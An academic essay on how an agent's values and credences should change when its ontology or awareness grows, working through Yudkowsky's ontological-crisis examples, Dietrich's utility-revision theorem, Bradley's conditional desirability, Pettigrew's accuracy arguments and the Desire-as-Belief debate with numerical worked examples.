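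Gillis's essay *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* claims that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to changes in its values, because such science forces it to radically revise its model of the world. The diamond case counts against this as a general rule. If the goal depends on a natural latent, an agent can replace its whole theory of matter and still pursue the same diamonds. But diamonds are an easy case, and Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers on the subject typically choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

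A diamond collector who learns about isotopes may become less sure what counts as a diamond. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, because it has two extra neutrons. *Ontology identification* compares the question of whether a carbon-14 diamond counts with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People could agree about the size of a chimpanzee's frontal cortex and its lack of recursive language but still disagree about how much we should care about chimpanzees, and no further fact about brains need settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky concludes that rebinding a goal to new terms can decide a question of value.

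Under the formula U⁺(*b*) = U(*f*(*b*)), all new states that correspond to one old state get the same utility by default, so a carbon-14 diamond counts in full if the old concept covered it. By the same reasoning, a patient whose old concept of "cured" included cures with lasting damage would have to value those cures at 10 as well. The patient may well disagree, and that would be a judgement about value that the translation can't supply.

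Some researchers hope that an AI could learn the translation from a finite set of human answers to factual questions. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant asks where the information about human values would come from if the translation requires it. Another suggests that it comes from assuming a true decision boundary, a line that determines for every case whether the concept applies. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary diamonds, but the dispute about chimpanzees is over where the line is.

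The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but "programmer" is also a term in the old ontology. Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose goal describes its programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which can find only quantum fields.

### Why the successor should inherit the value

Even a perfect translation leaves open whether the agent should value what it has found. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some conclude that there is no such thing as heat and despair. Others conclude that warmth is made of moving particles and go on valuing it. Because both groups accept the same physics, Yudkowsky calls "there is no such thing as heat" a disguised claim about value: that heat matters only if it is a basic part of the universe.

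Yudkowsky's own rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default we should feel about Y as we felt about X. He doesn't claim that logic requires this. Someone who stops caring about warmth after learning that it consists of moving particles is consistent, and so is someone who cares about the moving particles, and neither wants to become the other. His argument is addressed to people who haven't yet made up their minds, and he suggests that it wouldn't be very sensible for them to become agents whose utility function is zero everywhere.

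The translation view therefore needs a premise about value, even in its best case. Most people would accept this modest premise, but a designer has to build it into an artificial agent, because the agent has no prior feelings about warmth for Yudkowsky to appeal to.

The rule also gives less guidance when one old term turns out to cover several things. Pärnpuu treats such cases separately from simple reductions. Yudkowsky's example is someone who used to value the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single thing, warmth. By default, both inherit the value of warmth, but discovering how little they have in common might give the person a reason to care about only one.

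### Losing faith in a god

Dai doubts that losing faith is much of an ontological crisis. A model that contains gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter isn't very different from one that contains only the last three, which we can treat as the special case with zero gods. If so, the believer could already conceive of a world without God, and can reach their new beliefs by ordinary learning, without any growth in awareness. The diamond collector's model of matter changes far more, yet the collector's goal survives.

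The effect on the believer depends on what else they value. Suppose they care only about pleasing God and can spend their time praying or working in a hospital. Prayer has a utility of 1 and hospital work 0.5 if God exists, and both have a utility of 0 otherwise. Lowering their credence in God from 1 to 0.001 lowers the expected utilities to 0.001 and 0.0005, so prayer is still twice as good and they go on praying as before. Like Yudkowsky's atomic agent, they act for the sake of a tiny remaining probability. If their credence reaches zero, every option has the same expected utility and they have no reason to do anything.

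Suppose the believer also cares a little about the patients, so that hospital work has a utility of 0.01 if there is no God. They will switch to the hospital once their credence in God falls below about 0.02, because values they already had now determine the choice. On either set of utilities, there is no problem for the translation view to solve, since the old variable is still well-defined in the new model, where its value is that there is no God to please. For a believer who cared only about God, translating the goal correctly gives a utility function that assigns the same utility to all their options. If they want to do better than that, they have to revise their values.

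An agent could instead look for the nearest thing to the missing object, but Arbital gives an example of how this can go wrong. People once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Someone who had come to believe that caloric was what made warmth good might, on learning that it doesn't exist, transfer their affection to electricity as the closest thing to it. Yudkowsky thinks they should go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory, and attach those to what heat turned out to be. Likewise, someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants could despair, look for the closest thing to a god, or return to the moral feelings that the belief grew out of. Yudkowsky finds the last option the most appealing but regards all three as consistent.

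Another choice is how far back to go. Yudkowsky considers rescuing explicit moral theories wherever that isn't too great a stretch, distrusting those that came from fragile reasoning, or keeping only the original feelings. If people discard every conviction that has a factual mistake in its history, they may lose some of their best ones. He notes that Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. But a rule that preserved every explicit moral theory would also preserve the many that are incoherent or cruel.

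People can make these choices because their stated goals rest on feelings and convictions that remain when they give up a theory. An agent that has only a utility function over states has no such feelings or convictions to consult, so if the object of its goal doesn't exist, its programmers have to supply a new goal.

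## Is there a rule for utilities that matches the rule for credences?

A believer who loses faith can be left with no old values to work from, but the patient who thinks of a lasting side effect still has utilities for relief and for staying ill. Dietrich proved how such utilities may change if the agent's choices meet certain conditions. He derives a rule for credences from the same conditions, so his theorem is a natural place to look for a utility counterpart to reverse Bayesianism.

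### Three rules

Dietrich compares levels of awareness from the standpoint of an observer who knows every possibility in full detail. For this observer, each of the agent's outcomes is a set of fully described outcomes, although the agent may regard it as a single thing. Someone can think of "having close friends" as one outcome, for example, without having in mind the many forms that friendship could take. An outcome counts as preserved if it is the same set at both levels. So after the patient thinks of lasting damage, "cured" is preserved if it always excluded such damage, but not if it covered cures both with and without it.

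The agent maximises expected utility at every level, and three rules connect the levels.

- The utilities of preserved outcomes change only by an affine transformation, U⁺(x) = a × U(x) + b, with a greater than zero.
- The credences of preserved events change only in proportion, P⁺(E) = c × P(E).
- Enough events keep the same credence at every level.

Coin tosses illustrate the last rule. A patient may not have thought about tossing a fair coin ten times, but whenever they do, they give ten heads a credence of about one in a thousand. "Enough" means we can divide all the possibilities into such events, each with as small a credence as we like.

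The patient's utilities for a cure, relief and staying ill were 10, 6 and 0. The utility rule allows them to become 25, 17 and 5, which is each old number doubled, plus five. The difference between a cure and relief grows from 4 to 8, and the difference between relief and staying ill grows from 6 to 12, so their ratio is still 2 to 3. The rule does not allow 8.4, 6 and 0, because the differences would then be 2.4 and 6, a ratio of 2 to 5.

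The two rules look alike, but only the multiplier for credences is meaningful. If the patient multiplies their old credences by 0.8, they have given 0.2 to the side effect, but if they double their old utilities and add five, they have only changed the scale. So although Dietrich says his agent revises its utilities, the agent never changes its mind about how the old outcomes compare.

### One axiom for both rules

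The theorem has six axioms, adapted from Savage's. An agent satisfies them exactly when it maximises expected utility at each level and obeys the three rules. For an agent whose awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does it link levels of awareness? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank all the acts it conceives, without cycles. | No |
| Sure-thing principle | The agent's preference between two acts depends only on what they yield in the states where they differ. | Yes |
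| State independence | If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also does so on the supposition of any event it thinks possible. | No |
| Comparative probability | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | Yes, if the states are the same |
| Non-triviality | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. | No |
| Small events | The agent could divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part would not reverse a strict preference. | Yes |

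Savage's version of the last axiom requires the agent to conceive of infinitely many states. Dietrich requires only that the agent could refine its states when necessary, for instance by thinking of three throws of a die, which divide every state into 216. These added events must not change the agent's existing preferences, and the agent's ranking of acts that depend only on these events must be the same at every level of awareness.

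Dietrich's argument relies mainly on a version of the sure-thing principle that covers how the agent conceives the irrelevant states as well as what happens in them. If two acts have the same outcome whenever it doesn't rain, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on whether they think of dry weather as one state or several.

The credence rule follows from this in much the same way as it follows from awareness consistency in Karni and Vierø's model. Their proof uses gambles with known chances to fix the ratios between credences. Dietrich doesn't assume such gambles, so events like runs of coin tosses take their place.

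The utility rule applies when the states stay fixed and the patient thinks of a fourth outcome. The patient could already conceive of any act that leads only to the old outcomes, and the sure-thing principle requires them to rank all such acts as before. Since the old and new utilities represent the same ranking of those acts, they can differ on the old outcomes only by an affine transformation.

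The same axiom therefore constrains how both values and credences change. Dietrich compares part of his sure-thing principle to awareness consistency, and the fixed ranking of coin-toss acts to Karni and Vierø's invariant risk preferences. He also grants that it is debatable whether Savage's principle should apply across levels of awareness. An agent that rejected every link between levels could maximise expected utility at each one and still change the utilities of all its old outcomes when its awareness grew.

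The theorem also assumes that any list of outcomes the agent might be aware of can occur with any list of states. This excludes someone who can conceive of being popular only together with winning the lottery. The patient is close to this case, since thinking of a cure with lasting damage already involves thinking of a way the body might respond. To apply the theorem, we have to suppose that the patient could have had all four outcomes in mind but only the three original responses. That isn't absurd, because they could then say how much they would dislike the damage without connecting it to the treatment, but they may never be in that state of mind.

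### When is there anything to revise?

If only two outcomes survive, the utility rule fixes only their order. Suppose "cured" covered two kinds of cure and now splits, so that the preserved outcomes are relief and staying ill, with utilities of 6 and 0. Their new utilities may be 17 and 5, or 1,000 and 999, since some positive affine transformation connects any two pairs of numbers in the same order. The patient may place the two kinds of cure anywhere on the new scale. With one preserved outcome or none, the rule imposes no constraint. The credence rule is already informative with two old states, because it fixes the ratio between their credences. A utility scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, which two outcomes are enough to set, so the rule constrains more than order only when at least three outcomes survive.

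Two surviving outcomes can still fix the utility scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale. Dietrich proves that if the same two outcomes appear at every level of awareness, we can choose the scales so that every surviving outcome keeps the same utility. We could set relief at 6 and staying ill at 0 at every level, and under the rule every other surviving outcome would then keep its utility too.

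Yet he calls the revision of utilities a "genuine necessity", because there may be no such pair. In an invented example, a diner thinks only of the four dishes on the menu in front of them. Any two menus in the table have just two dishes in common.

| | Soup | Salad | Pasta | Pizza | Curry | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Menu 2 | | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Menu 3 | 2 | 4 | | | 0 | 1 |

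The diner obeys the rule, because they always rank the shared dishes the same way. But on the first menu, the step in utility from soup to salad equals the step from pasta to pizza. On the second, the step from pasta to pizza equals the step from curry to stew. On the third, the step from soup to salad is twice the step from curry to stew. No single list of six utilities fits all three menus. We can rescale the second menu's utilities to match the first's, and the third's to match the second's, but then the third's don't match the first's.

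This can happen only if the agent loses sight of outcomes and later recovers them, or if we compare different paths its awareness might have taken. In a single history in which awareness only grows, the agent never loses sight of an outcome, so we can match each new scale to the one before it without changing the numbers for preserved outcomes. Those numbers may have to change in Dietrich's model, because he allows the framing of a decision to change what the agent has in mind. They don't have to change for the patient, or for an agent in Karni and Vierø's model who discovers outcomes and never forgets any. In those cases, Dietrich's utility rule agrees with Karni and Vierø's practice of keeping the old utilities fixed.

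### An agent that values by rank

The utility rule does exclude some agents, including one that Dietrich describes. This agent sorts outcomes, which are numbers from 0 to 100, into intervals and gives each interval a utility equal to its rank from the bottom. If the agent distinguishes only the lower and upper halves, the upper half has a utility of 2. If the agent then splits the lower half at 10, the upper half has a utility of 3.

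That change alone doesn't violate the rule, because only one interval survives. But suppose the numbers are exam marks and a student sorts them into four bands, 0–24, 25–49, 50–74 and 75–99, with utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The student then starts to distinguish marks in the fifties from marks of 60 to 74. The utility of the top band rises to 5, while the two lowest stay at 1 and 2. The steps in utility between these three surviving bands were 1 and 2, and they are now 1 and 3.

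Before the discovery, the student was indifferent between a certain mark in the second band and a gamble with a one-third chance of the top band and a two-thirds chance of the bottom one, because both were worth 2. Now the gamble is worth 2⅓, so the student will take it, although neither option could lead to the band that has split. This violates the sure-thing principle, which requires the student to keep the same ranking of the acts they could conceive of both before and after the discovery.

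The student could never break the rule with three bands or fewer, because any two different lists would share at most two bands. A student who valued each band by its midpoint wouldn't break it with any number of bands, since a band's midpoint doesn't depend on how the student divides the rest of the scale. The rule thus forbids valuing things by comparison with whatever else comes to mind.

### The number that neither rule supplies

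Suppose "cured" always meant a cure without lasting damage, so that all three old outcomes survive, and the patient gives the side effect a credence of 0.2. By the credence rule, the old credences fall to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. By the utility rule, we can leave the old utilities at 10, 6 and 0. If u is the utility of a cure with lasting damage, the new treatment's expected utility is

0.40 × 10 + 0.24 × 6 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.20 × u = 5.44 + 0.2 × u

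The old treatment is still worth 6, so the patient should take the new one only if u is above 2.8. On the scale of 25, 17 and 5, the threshold is 10.6, which is the same point between staying ill and relief. Neither rule determines whether u is above the threshold. The utility rule applies only to outcomes that the agent has already valued, and it puts no upper or lower limit on the utility of a new one. De Blanc's averaging would keep u between 0 and 10.

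The threshold also depends on the credence in the side effect, which the credence rule leaves open. For a credence of q, the threshold is 6.8 − 0.8/q. At 0.1, the patient should take the new treatment if a cure with damage is worth more than −1.2, and at 0.5, only if it is worth more than 5.2. The patient therefore needs both a credence in the side effect and a utility for a cure with damage, and the rules for old credences and old utilities don't help with either.

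The patient at least has a definite question to answer, which is whether they would rather have the cure with its damage than a gamble with about a 47 per cent chance of relief and a 53 per cent chance of staying ill. The gamble has a utility of 2.8, so if they prefer the cure with its damage, they should take the new treatment. Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, distinguishes revising an opinion from forming a new one when the need arises, and the patient has to form a new one.

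The patient may not need a precise number. Bradley (2009), in *Revising incomplete attitudes*, represents someone with unsettled opinions by a set of permissible pairs of credences and desirabilities. If the patient is sure of the 0.2 and thinks that anything from 3 to 8 would be a reasonable utility for a cure with damage, the new treatment is better on every permissible pair. If the range runs from 0 to 5, the new treatment is better on some pairs but not on others, and the patient has to think harder about what the damage would be like.

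### Splitting "cured"

If "cured" covered both kinds of cure, the utility rule constrains the patient very little, and so does the credence rule. Only partial response and no response survive as states, and the credence rule keeps their credences in the ratio 3 to 2. It doesn't require the credences in the two kinds of full response to add up to the old 0.5. Dietrich gives the example of someone who considers war between two countries likely when thinking of it simply as "war", but unlikely when thinking of it as an attack by one country or the other, because each attack seems implausible. His axioms allow this because no description of the war is available both before and after the change.

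He contrasts such agents with a *classical* one, whose evaluations don't depend on how finely it describes things. A classical agent's credence in an event is the same under every description, so its credences in the parts must add up to its credence in the whole. Its utility for a coarse outcome, such as "rich", is the average of its utilities for the parts, "very rich" and "moderately rich", weighted by their probabilities.

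The classical requirement fixes the utility of a merged outcome. Suppose a patient assigns a utility of 14 to a cure without damage and 4 to a cure with damage, thinks that 60 per cent of cures are free of damage, and then stops distinguishing the two. "Cured" must then have a utility of 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10. Dietrich's three rules alone would allow it to have a utility of 20, more than either of its parts.

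Awareness growth runs the other way. The patient starts with 10 and has to find the parts:

10 = w × U⁺(cured without damage) + (1 − w) × U⁺(cured with damage)

Here w is the probability that a cure is free of damage. This is one equation with three unknowns. Even if the patient knows that w is 0.6, all these pairs satisfy it:

| Cured without damage | Cured with damage | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
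| 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | −5 | 10 |

The equation does impose one constraint. If the patient thinks damage makes a cure worth less than 10, they must now think a cure without damage is worth more than 10.

It also means, surprisingly, that a classical patient who thinks of the side effect never has a reason to switch to the old treatment, because they have only described the same prospects in more detail. If the old credence of 0.5 in a cure splits into 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the new treatment is worth 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.8, as before. Any other pair in the table gives the same answer. A patient who is shocked by the discovery must have been using 10 as the utility of a cure without damage, so the expansion analysis, with its threshold of 2.8, is the right one for them.

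Whether the 10 already accounts for the damage depends on how the patient arrived at it. Suppose the patient had met many people who were cured of the illness, and some seemed less happy with the result for reasons the patient never identified. The patient's 10 may then be an estimate for a typical cure, with the damage already included. A patient who pictured getting up and walking home was evaluating a cure without damage. As with credences, a rule can't settle this, because both patients begin with the same number.

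Dietrich presents the classical agent as a benchmark and doubts that it is realistic. It is odd for someone to evaluate "cured" as if aware of every kind of cure while being unable to think of them. He finds this easier to accept if the agent could think of the details but leaves them out for simplicity. That may describe a patient who knows treatments can have side effects and hasn't bothered to consider them, but not one who lacks the concept of a side effect.

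Even for an agent who could think of the details, the averaging has a weakness. Dietrich attaches the weight w to the outcome, so the weight is the same whichever act produces it. Suppose surgery offers the same chances of a cure and of relief as the new treatment, but never causes lasting damage. On the coarse description, both options score 6.8. On the fine one, where a cure has utility 14 without lasting damage and 4 with it, surgery scores 0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. A cure by surgery is worth 14 to this patient and a cure by the new treatment is worth 10 on average, so no single utility for "cured" is right for both.

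### Credence and desirability for the same propositions

Dietrich suggests that a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker might supply axioms for classical utilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built his decision theory on the same theorem. Savage gives credences to events and utilities to outcomes, but Jeffrey's agent has both a credence and a desirability for every proposition. For two incompatible propositions X and Y,

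V(X or Y) = [P(X) × V(X) + P(Y) × V(Y)] / P(X or Y)

V is the desirability of a proposition, or how good it would be to learn that it is true. The averaging that Dietrich treats as a benchmark is an axiom for Jeffrey, with the agent's own credences as the weights. This solves the surgery problem, because "cured by surgery" and "cured by the new treatment" are different propositions, each with its own average.

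Values can also depend on beliefs. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) distinguishes preference changes that come from beliefs from those that come from tastes, and develops an account of the first kind. Someone who learns that red wine lowers the risk of a heart attack and white wine doesn't may come to prefer red. Someone who plans to take the children to the park if they get off work early may find getting off early more attractive when the forecast rules out rain.

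The patient values a cure without damage at 14 and a cure with damage at 4, so "cured" has a desirability of 10 if they believe that 40 per cent of cures involve damage. If they learn that the figure is 70 per cent, "cured" drops to 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7. Relief stays at 6 and staying ill at 0, so the gap between "cured" and relief shrinks from 4 to 1, while the gap between relief and staying ill remains 6. Dietrich's utility rule forbids such a change, since in his theorem utilities depend only on which outcomes the agent conceives. But the patient has only learned a fact and their tastes are the same, so a rule for desirabilities has to hold something else fixed.

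Bradley holds conditional desirabilities fixed. The desirability of X given A is

V(X | A) = V(A and X) − V(A)

The conditional desirability of X given A is, in effect, the difference that X would make if A were true. By convention, a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of zero, since it is no longer news. When an agent learns A and nothing else, its old desirabilities conditional on A become its new desirabilities, just as conditionalisation turns old conditional credences into new credences. Bradley gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Once the guest has phoned to find out, the matching conditional preference becomes their preference. *Conditional desirability* describes such attitudes as the part of the agent's present attitudes that comes from considering that the condition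 may be true, not as forecasts of how the agent will feel.

This rule is no use for a new possibility, because the patient has no old desirability for "cured and damaged". We would have to look for a desirability version of Bradley's rule for awareness growth. In his 2022 reply to critics, Bradley states the conservative principle behind that rule only for credences, but his reason for it, that an agent shouldn't revise an attitude without cause, isn't specific to credences. In his outline of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley says the book's treatment of changing one's mind covers beliefs and desires together.

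His definition of conditional desirability suggests what the counterpart would be. The credence rule requires the new credences, given the old possibilities, to equal the old credences. If O is the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true, the desirability version is

V⁺(X and O) − V⁺(O) = V(X)

Suppose the patient has already decided on the new treatment, and gives a cure with damage a credence of 0.2 and a utility of 0. We subtract the treatment's expected utility from each outcome's utility, so that what is certain has a desirability of zero. The expected utility is 6.8 before the discovery and 5.44 after it.

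| | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|
| Cured without damage | 3.2 | 4.56 |
| Relieved | −0.8 | 0.56 |
| Uncured | −6.8 | −5.44 |
| Cured with damage | none | −5.44 |

The desirability of every old outcome has risen by 1.36, which is the new desirability of O, so the patient satisfies the rule. Relief has gone from bad news to good news because there is now also the damage to worry about, although the patient likes relief as much as before. The rule would also hold if the damage had a utility of 5 or −20, so the patient can't use it to decide what utility to give the damage.

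Unlike Dietrich's rule, this version has the defect of depending on the credence rule, because the desirability of O is an average that uses the credences of the old outcomes. The patient who remembers the questionnaire, and moves to credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the old outcomes, now expects a utility of 7.75 if one of them is true. Given O, a cure without damage then has a desirability of 10 − 7.75 = 2.25, not 3.2. So the patient breaks the desirability rule as well as the credence rule, even though their utilities for a cure, relief and staying ill haven't changed. Any counterexample that shifts this average also counts against the desirability rule. To isolate values, we would have to compare the utility differences between outcomes described finely enough that beliefs no longer affect their utilities, as Dietrich's rule does.

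The philosopher James Joyce objects to Bradley's definition itself. If the patient supposes that the damage has happened, its conditional desirability is zero, which suggests that there is nothing to regret. Joyce prefers an absolute measure, the desirability of the whole situation in which both the supposition and the proposition are true. He thinks agents need this measure to make choices. In his example, someone deciding between birding and surfing doesn't know whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks this person has to compare how good it would be for the friend to bring binoculars if the person goes birding with how good it would be if the person goes surfing.

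In his reply, Bradley accepts that both measures make sense but denies that the choice requires such comparisons. The person can work out the average value of birding, with and without the binoculars, do the same for surfing, and choose the one with the higher average. Bradley also finds it odd to use an absolute measure for desirability and a relative one for probability, as Joyce does.

The dispute makes no difference to the choice between treatments, but it does matter to whether thinking of the damage has made the patient's prospects look worse. On Bradley's scale, the patient's overall situation has a desirability of zero both before and after, so the scale can't show a loss. On an absolute scale it falls from 6.8 to 5.44, but that comparison assumes the old outcomes are worth as much to the patient as before, which the patient's choices can't show.

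## Do the arguments for the credence rules also hold for values?

A patient who breaks reverse Bayesianism, or Dietrich's rule for utilities, could reasonably ask why that is wrong. Both rules follow from axioms about choice, but anyone who breaks a rule will also reject one of the axioms behind it. Philosophers have tried to defend conditionalisation more persuasively, by arguing that people who don't follow it end up with less accurate beliefs or lose money. Pettigrew takes six such arguments, all of which support conditionalisation when a person gets new evidence, and works out what each supports when awareness grows.

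### Why the arguments disagree when awareness grows

Three of the arguments are practical and concern the benefits of the choices that a person's credences lead to. The other three concern accuracy. A credence is accurate if it is close to 1 when the proposition is true and close to 0 when it is false, and a common penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the difference between the credence and that value. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Given that same credence, they would expect a penalty of 0.28 if they moved to 0.8. Under this measure, people always expect their current credence to be more accurate than any other, and the accuracy arguments depend on this property.

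Each accuracy argument has a practical twin, so there are three basic ideas.

| Idea | With new evidence | When awareness grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the plan for changing your credences that you expect to do best (Brown; Greaves and Wallace) | Plan to conditionalise | No constraint |
| Avoid plans that are certain to leave you worse off than you could have been (Lewis; Briggs and Pettigrew) | Plan to conditionalise | Your old credences must be a weighted average of the new ones you might adopt |
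| Let your old credences choose the new ones, ignoring states that the evidence rules out (Gallow) | Conditionalise | Refinement: keep your old credences. Expansion: no constraint |

The idea of choosing the best plan fails first. A person can plan in advance what to believe if a test is positive, but can't plan what to believe on thinking of leftists without already thinking of them. Pettigrew suggests treating the plan as a disposition that the person need not know about. But the person still can't calculate how well a plan would do on average, because the old states specify only whether Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, not how the person's awareness will grow.

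The requirement to avoid certain losses still applies, but it rules out very little. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 that Jan is on the left and 1/2 that Jan is on the right. They plan to lower their credence in "left" to 5/12 if they come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if they come to distinguish two kinds of conservative. Neither change has any rationale, but the two new credences average 1/2, so nobody can set up bets that exploit the plan. Only one of the changes will actually happen, and for any change we can imagine an opposite one that would have balanced it.

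Gallow's idea gives the strictest result. When evidence rules out some states, we stop caring how accurate our credences would be in them, and conditionalising then has the highest expected accuracy by our old credences. If awareness grows by refinement, no state is ruled out, so keeping the old credences has the highest expected accuracy. Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan and divides their credence equally between Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative. They then learn that liberals may be ordoliberals or classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks they may reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because they would have done so if they had known of all four from the start. This raises their credence that Jan is liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

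Awkwardly, the same reasoning would permit someone who learned of ten kinds of centrist to raise their credence in centrism from 1/3 to 10/12 without learning anything about Jan. But Pettigrew claims only that the change is permissible, and only for someone whose original credences were based solely on the list of options.

In an expansion, the old credences give no guidance, because they add up to one over a list that turns out to be incomplete. A bookmaker could also exploit them. Someone with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three positions will pay £1 for each of three tickets, one per position, that pay £3 if Jan holds that position. The bettor breaks even if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. The bettor can lose but can't win, which is a reason to change the credences but doesn't show what they should become.

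### When old credences lose their authority

Gallow's idea works only if the person still trusts their old credences to judge the new ones. Pettigrew holds that different people can reasonably respond to the same evidence with different credences. If so, a person's credences have authority for them only because they see the world through those credences, and no rule requires them to keep doing so. People can stand back from their old beliefs because of grief, illness or a first encounter with a sceptical hypothesis, such as the idea that the world began five minutes ago, complete with our memories.

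Awareness growth tends to make people abandon old credences more often than evidence does, because people have usually considered in advance that they might get a given piece of evidence. Normally they abandon only the related credences. Someone who thinks of leftists for the first time may abandon their old credences about Jan's politics but not those about how many white rhinos are left. On Pettigrew's account, whether a credence keeps its authority is a fact about the person. People usually abandon a credence when they see that they would have had a different one if they had known of the new possibility from the start.

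We could describe a patient's utilities in the same way. They have authority as long as the patient still sees the treatments through them, and thinking of lasting damage might end that. But if we try to copy Gallow's argument, we find a difference. Suppose the utility of a cure has fallen from 10 to 8.4, with relief at 6 and staying ill at 0. Given a choice between certain relief and a 65 per cent chance of a cure, the patient now takes relief, because the gamble is worth only 5.46. By the old utilities, the gamble was worth 6.5, so the patient has lost 0.5 by changing. By the new utilities, the patient would have lost 0.54 by keeping the old ones.

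Each set of utilities is best by its own standard, just as each set of credences is. But we can later check which set of credences was closer to the truth. An accuracy argument for values would need something to compare utilities against, as truth is for credences.

### What could a utility be accurate about?

One candidate is how good the outcome really is. If rational people desire things to the degree that they believe them to be good, every argument about how beliefs should change will also apply to desires. The philosopher David Lewis called this claim the Desire-as-Belief thesis and tried to refute it. He took it to be opposed to David Hume's view that no belief requires a desire. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain, Lewis measures desirability on a scale from 0 to 1 and writes Å for the proposition that A is good. The thesis is then

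V(A) = P(Å)

In Lewis's simpler argument, if the thesis always holds, it must still hold after someone learns that A is true, so their new desirability for A will be P(Å | A). Lewis also assumes that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is, which Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) call Invariance in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*. It follows that P(Å) = P(Å | A), so learning A can never change how likely the person thinks it is that A is good.

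A person who satisfies that equation can stop satisfying it after learning something new. Let A be the proposition that a new clinic opens, and suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of A and Å and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations then has credence 0.25. If the person learns that at least one of A and Å is true, that rules out one combination and raises the others to 1/3 each. P(Å) is now 2/3, but P(Å | A) is still 1/2, so A and Å are no longer independent.

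Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using, something already certain is not news. A person who is almost sure of surviving the day would not be much cheered to hear that they will. So learning A normally changes A's desirability, and the equation doesn't follow.

Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a completely specific description of the world would include what is good in it, so we could evaluate it without consulting our own beliefs about goodness. On this view, if we suppose that pain is the only good and that everyone is about to be in agony, we have to say that this would be good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that someone who accepts the Desire-as-Belief thesis needn't accept that such propositions exist.

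Even so, they reject the thesis in this form, because it allows only two levels of goodness. Suppose that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, and saving both is about twice as desirable as saving her alone. According to the thesis, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be nearly 2, but credences cannot exceed 1. With six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any one of them could be at most 1/6.

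They prefer a version due to John Broome, in which the world can be good to many different degrees. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

V(A) = sum over all degrees *i* of *i* × P(Gᵢ | A)

One version of the Desire-as-Belief thesis says that we should desire A to the degree that we expect things to be good if A is true. This follows from Jeffrey's averaging formula if we group worlds by how desirable they are. But learning A changes how desirable A is without changing the credences used to calculate the expectation, since they already assume that A is true. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that which worlds count as good to a given degree depends on the agent's current desirabilities. Hájek and Pettit had earlier defended the thesis by letting the content of "good" vary with a person's attitudes. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it "too easy".

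If "good to degree 8" describes the worlds that a person currently values at 8, everyone is perfectly accurate about every fully described world, however their values change. That makes accuracy too easy to achieve for an accuracy argument to work. A patient who values a cure at 10 and later at 8.4 also takes back nothing they once believed, because the content of "good" has changed between the two dates. Hájek and Pettit answer a similar worry about disagreements between people. They argue that if we assume people's minds work alike, a difference in their attitudes is a sign that someone has formed theirs badly. A patient could treat a change in their own attitudes the same way, but would still need another way to tell which attitude was badly formed.

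Broome's thesis doesn't force this conclusion, because he thinks people can accept it whether or not they believe that goodness depends on desires. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that learning A changes the numbers but not the ranking of worlds by goodness, and that an objectivist can hold that this ranking doesn't depend on anyone's desires. For an objectivist, the patient's utility for a cure with lasting damage is an estimate of how good that cure is, and can be wrong. The patient would then need credences about goodness, which raise the same problem as credences about Jan's politics, where Pettigrew's arguments give conflicting answers. The objectivist also has to assume that there are facts about goodness, whereas it is uncontroversial that there is a fact about whether Jan is a leftist.

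### Accuracy relative to what a person wants for its own sake

Williams (2022), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, finds a target for some desires without assuming that goodness is objective. People who want a painful deep massage, for example, usually want it for its benefits, not for its own sake. Williams holds that what we want for its own sake sets the standard for what we want as a means. The *actual value* of an option is how much the person intrinsically values the world that would result from taking it. The closer the person's desire for the option is to that value, the more *apt* the desire is. Williams measures the gap by squaring it, as for credences.

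Suppose a treatment has an actual value of 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, and an insurance policy has an actual value of 0 if the treatment works and 10 if it fails. A patient who values each at 8 has a total penalty of 2² + 8² = 68 whether or not the treatment works. Valuing each at 5 would reduce the penalty to 50 in both cases. Williams proves that the only desires that can't be improved in this way are those that equal the expected actual values under a single set of credences, as expected utility theory requires.

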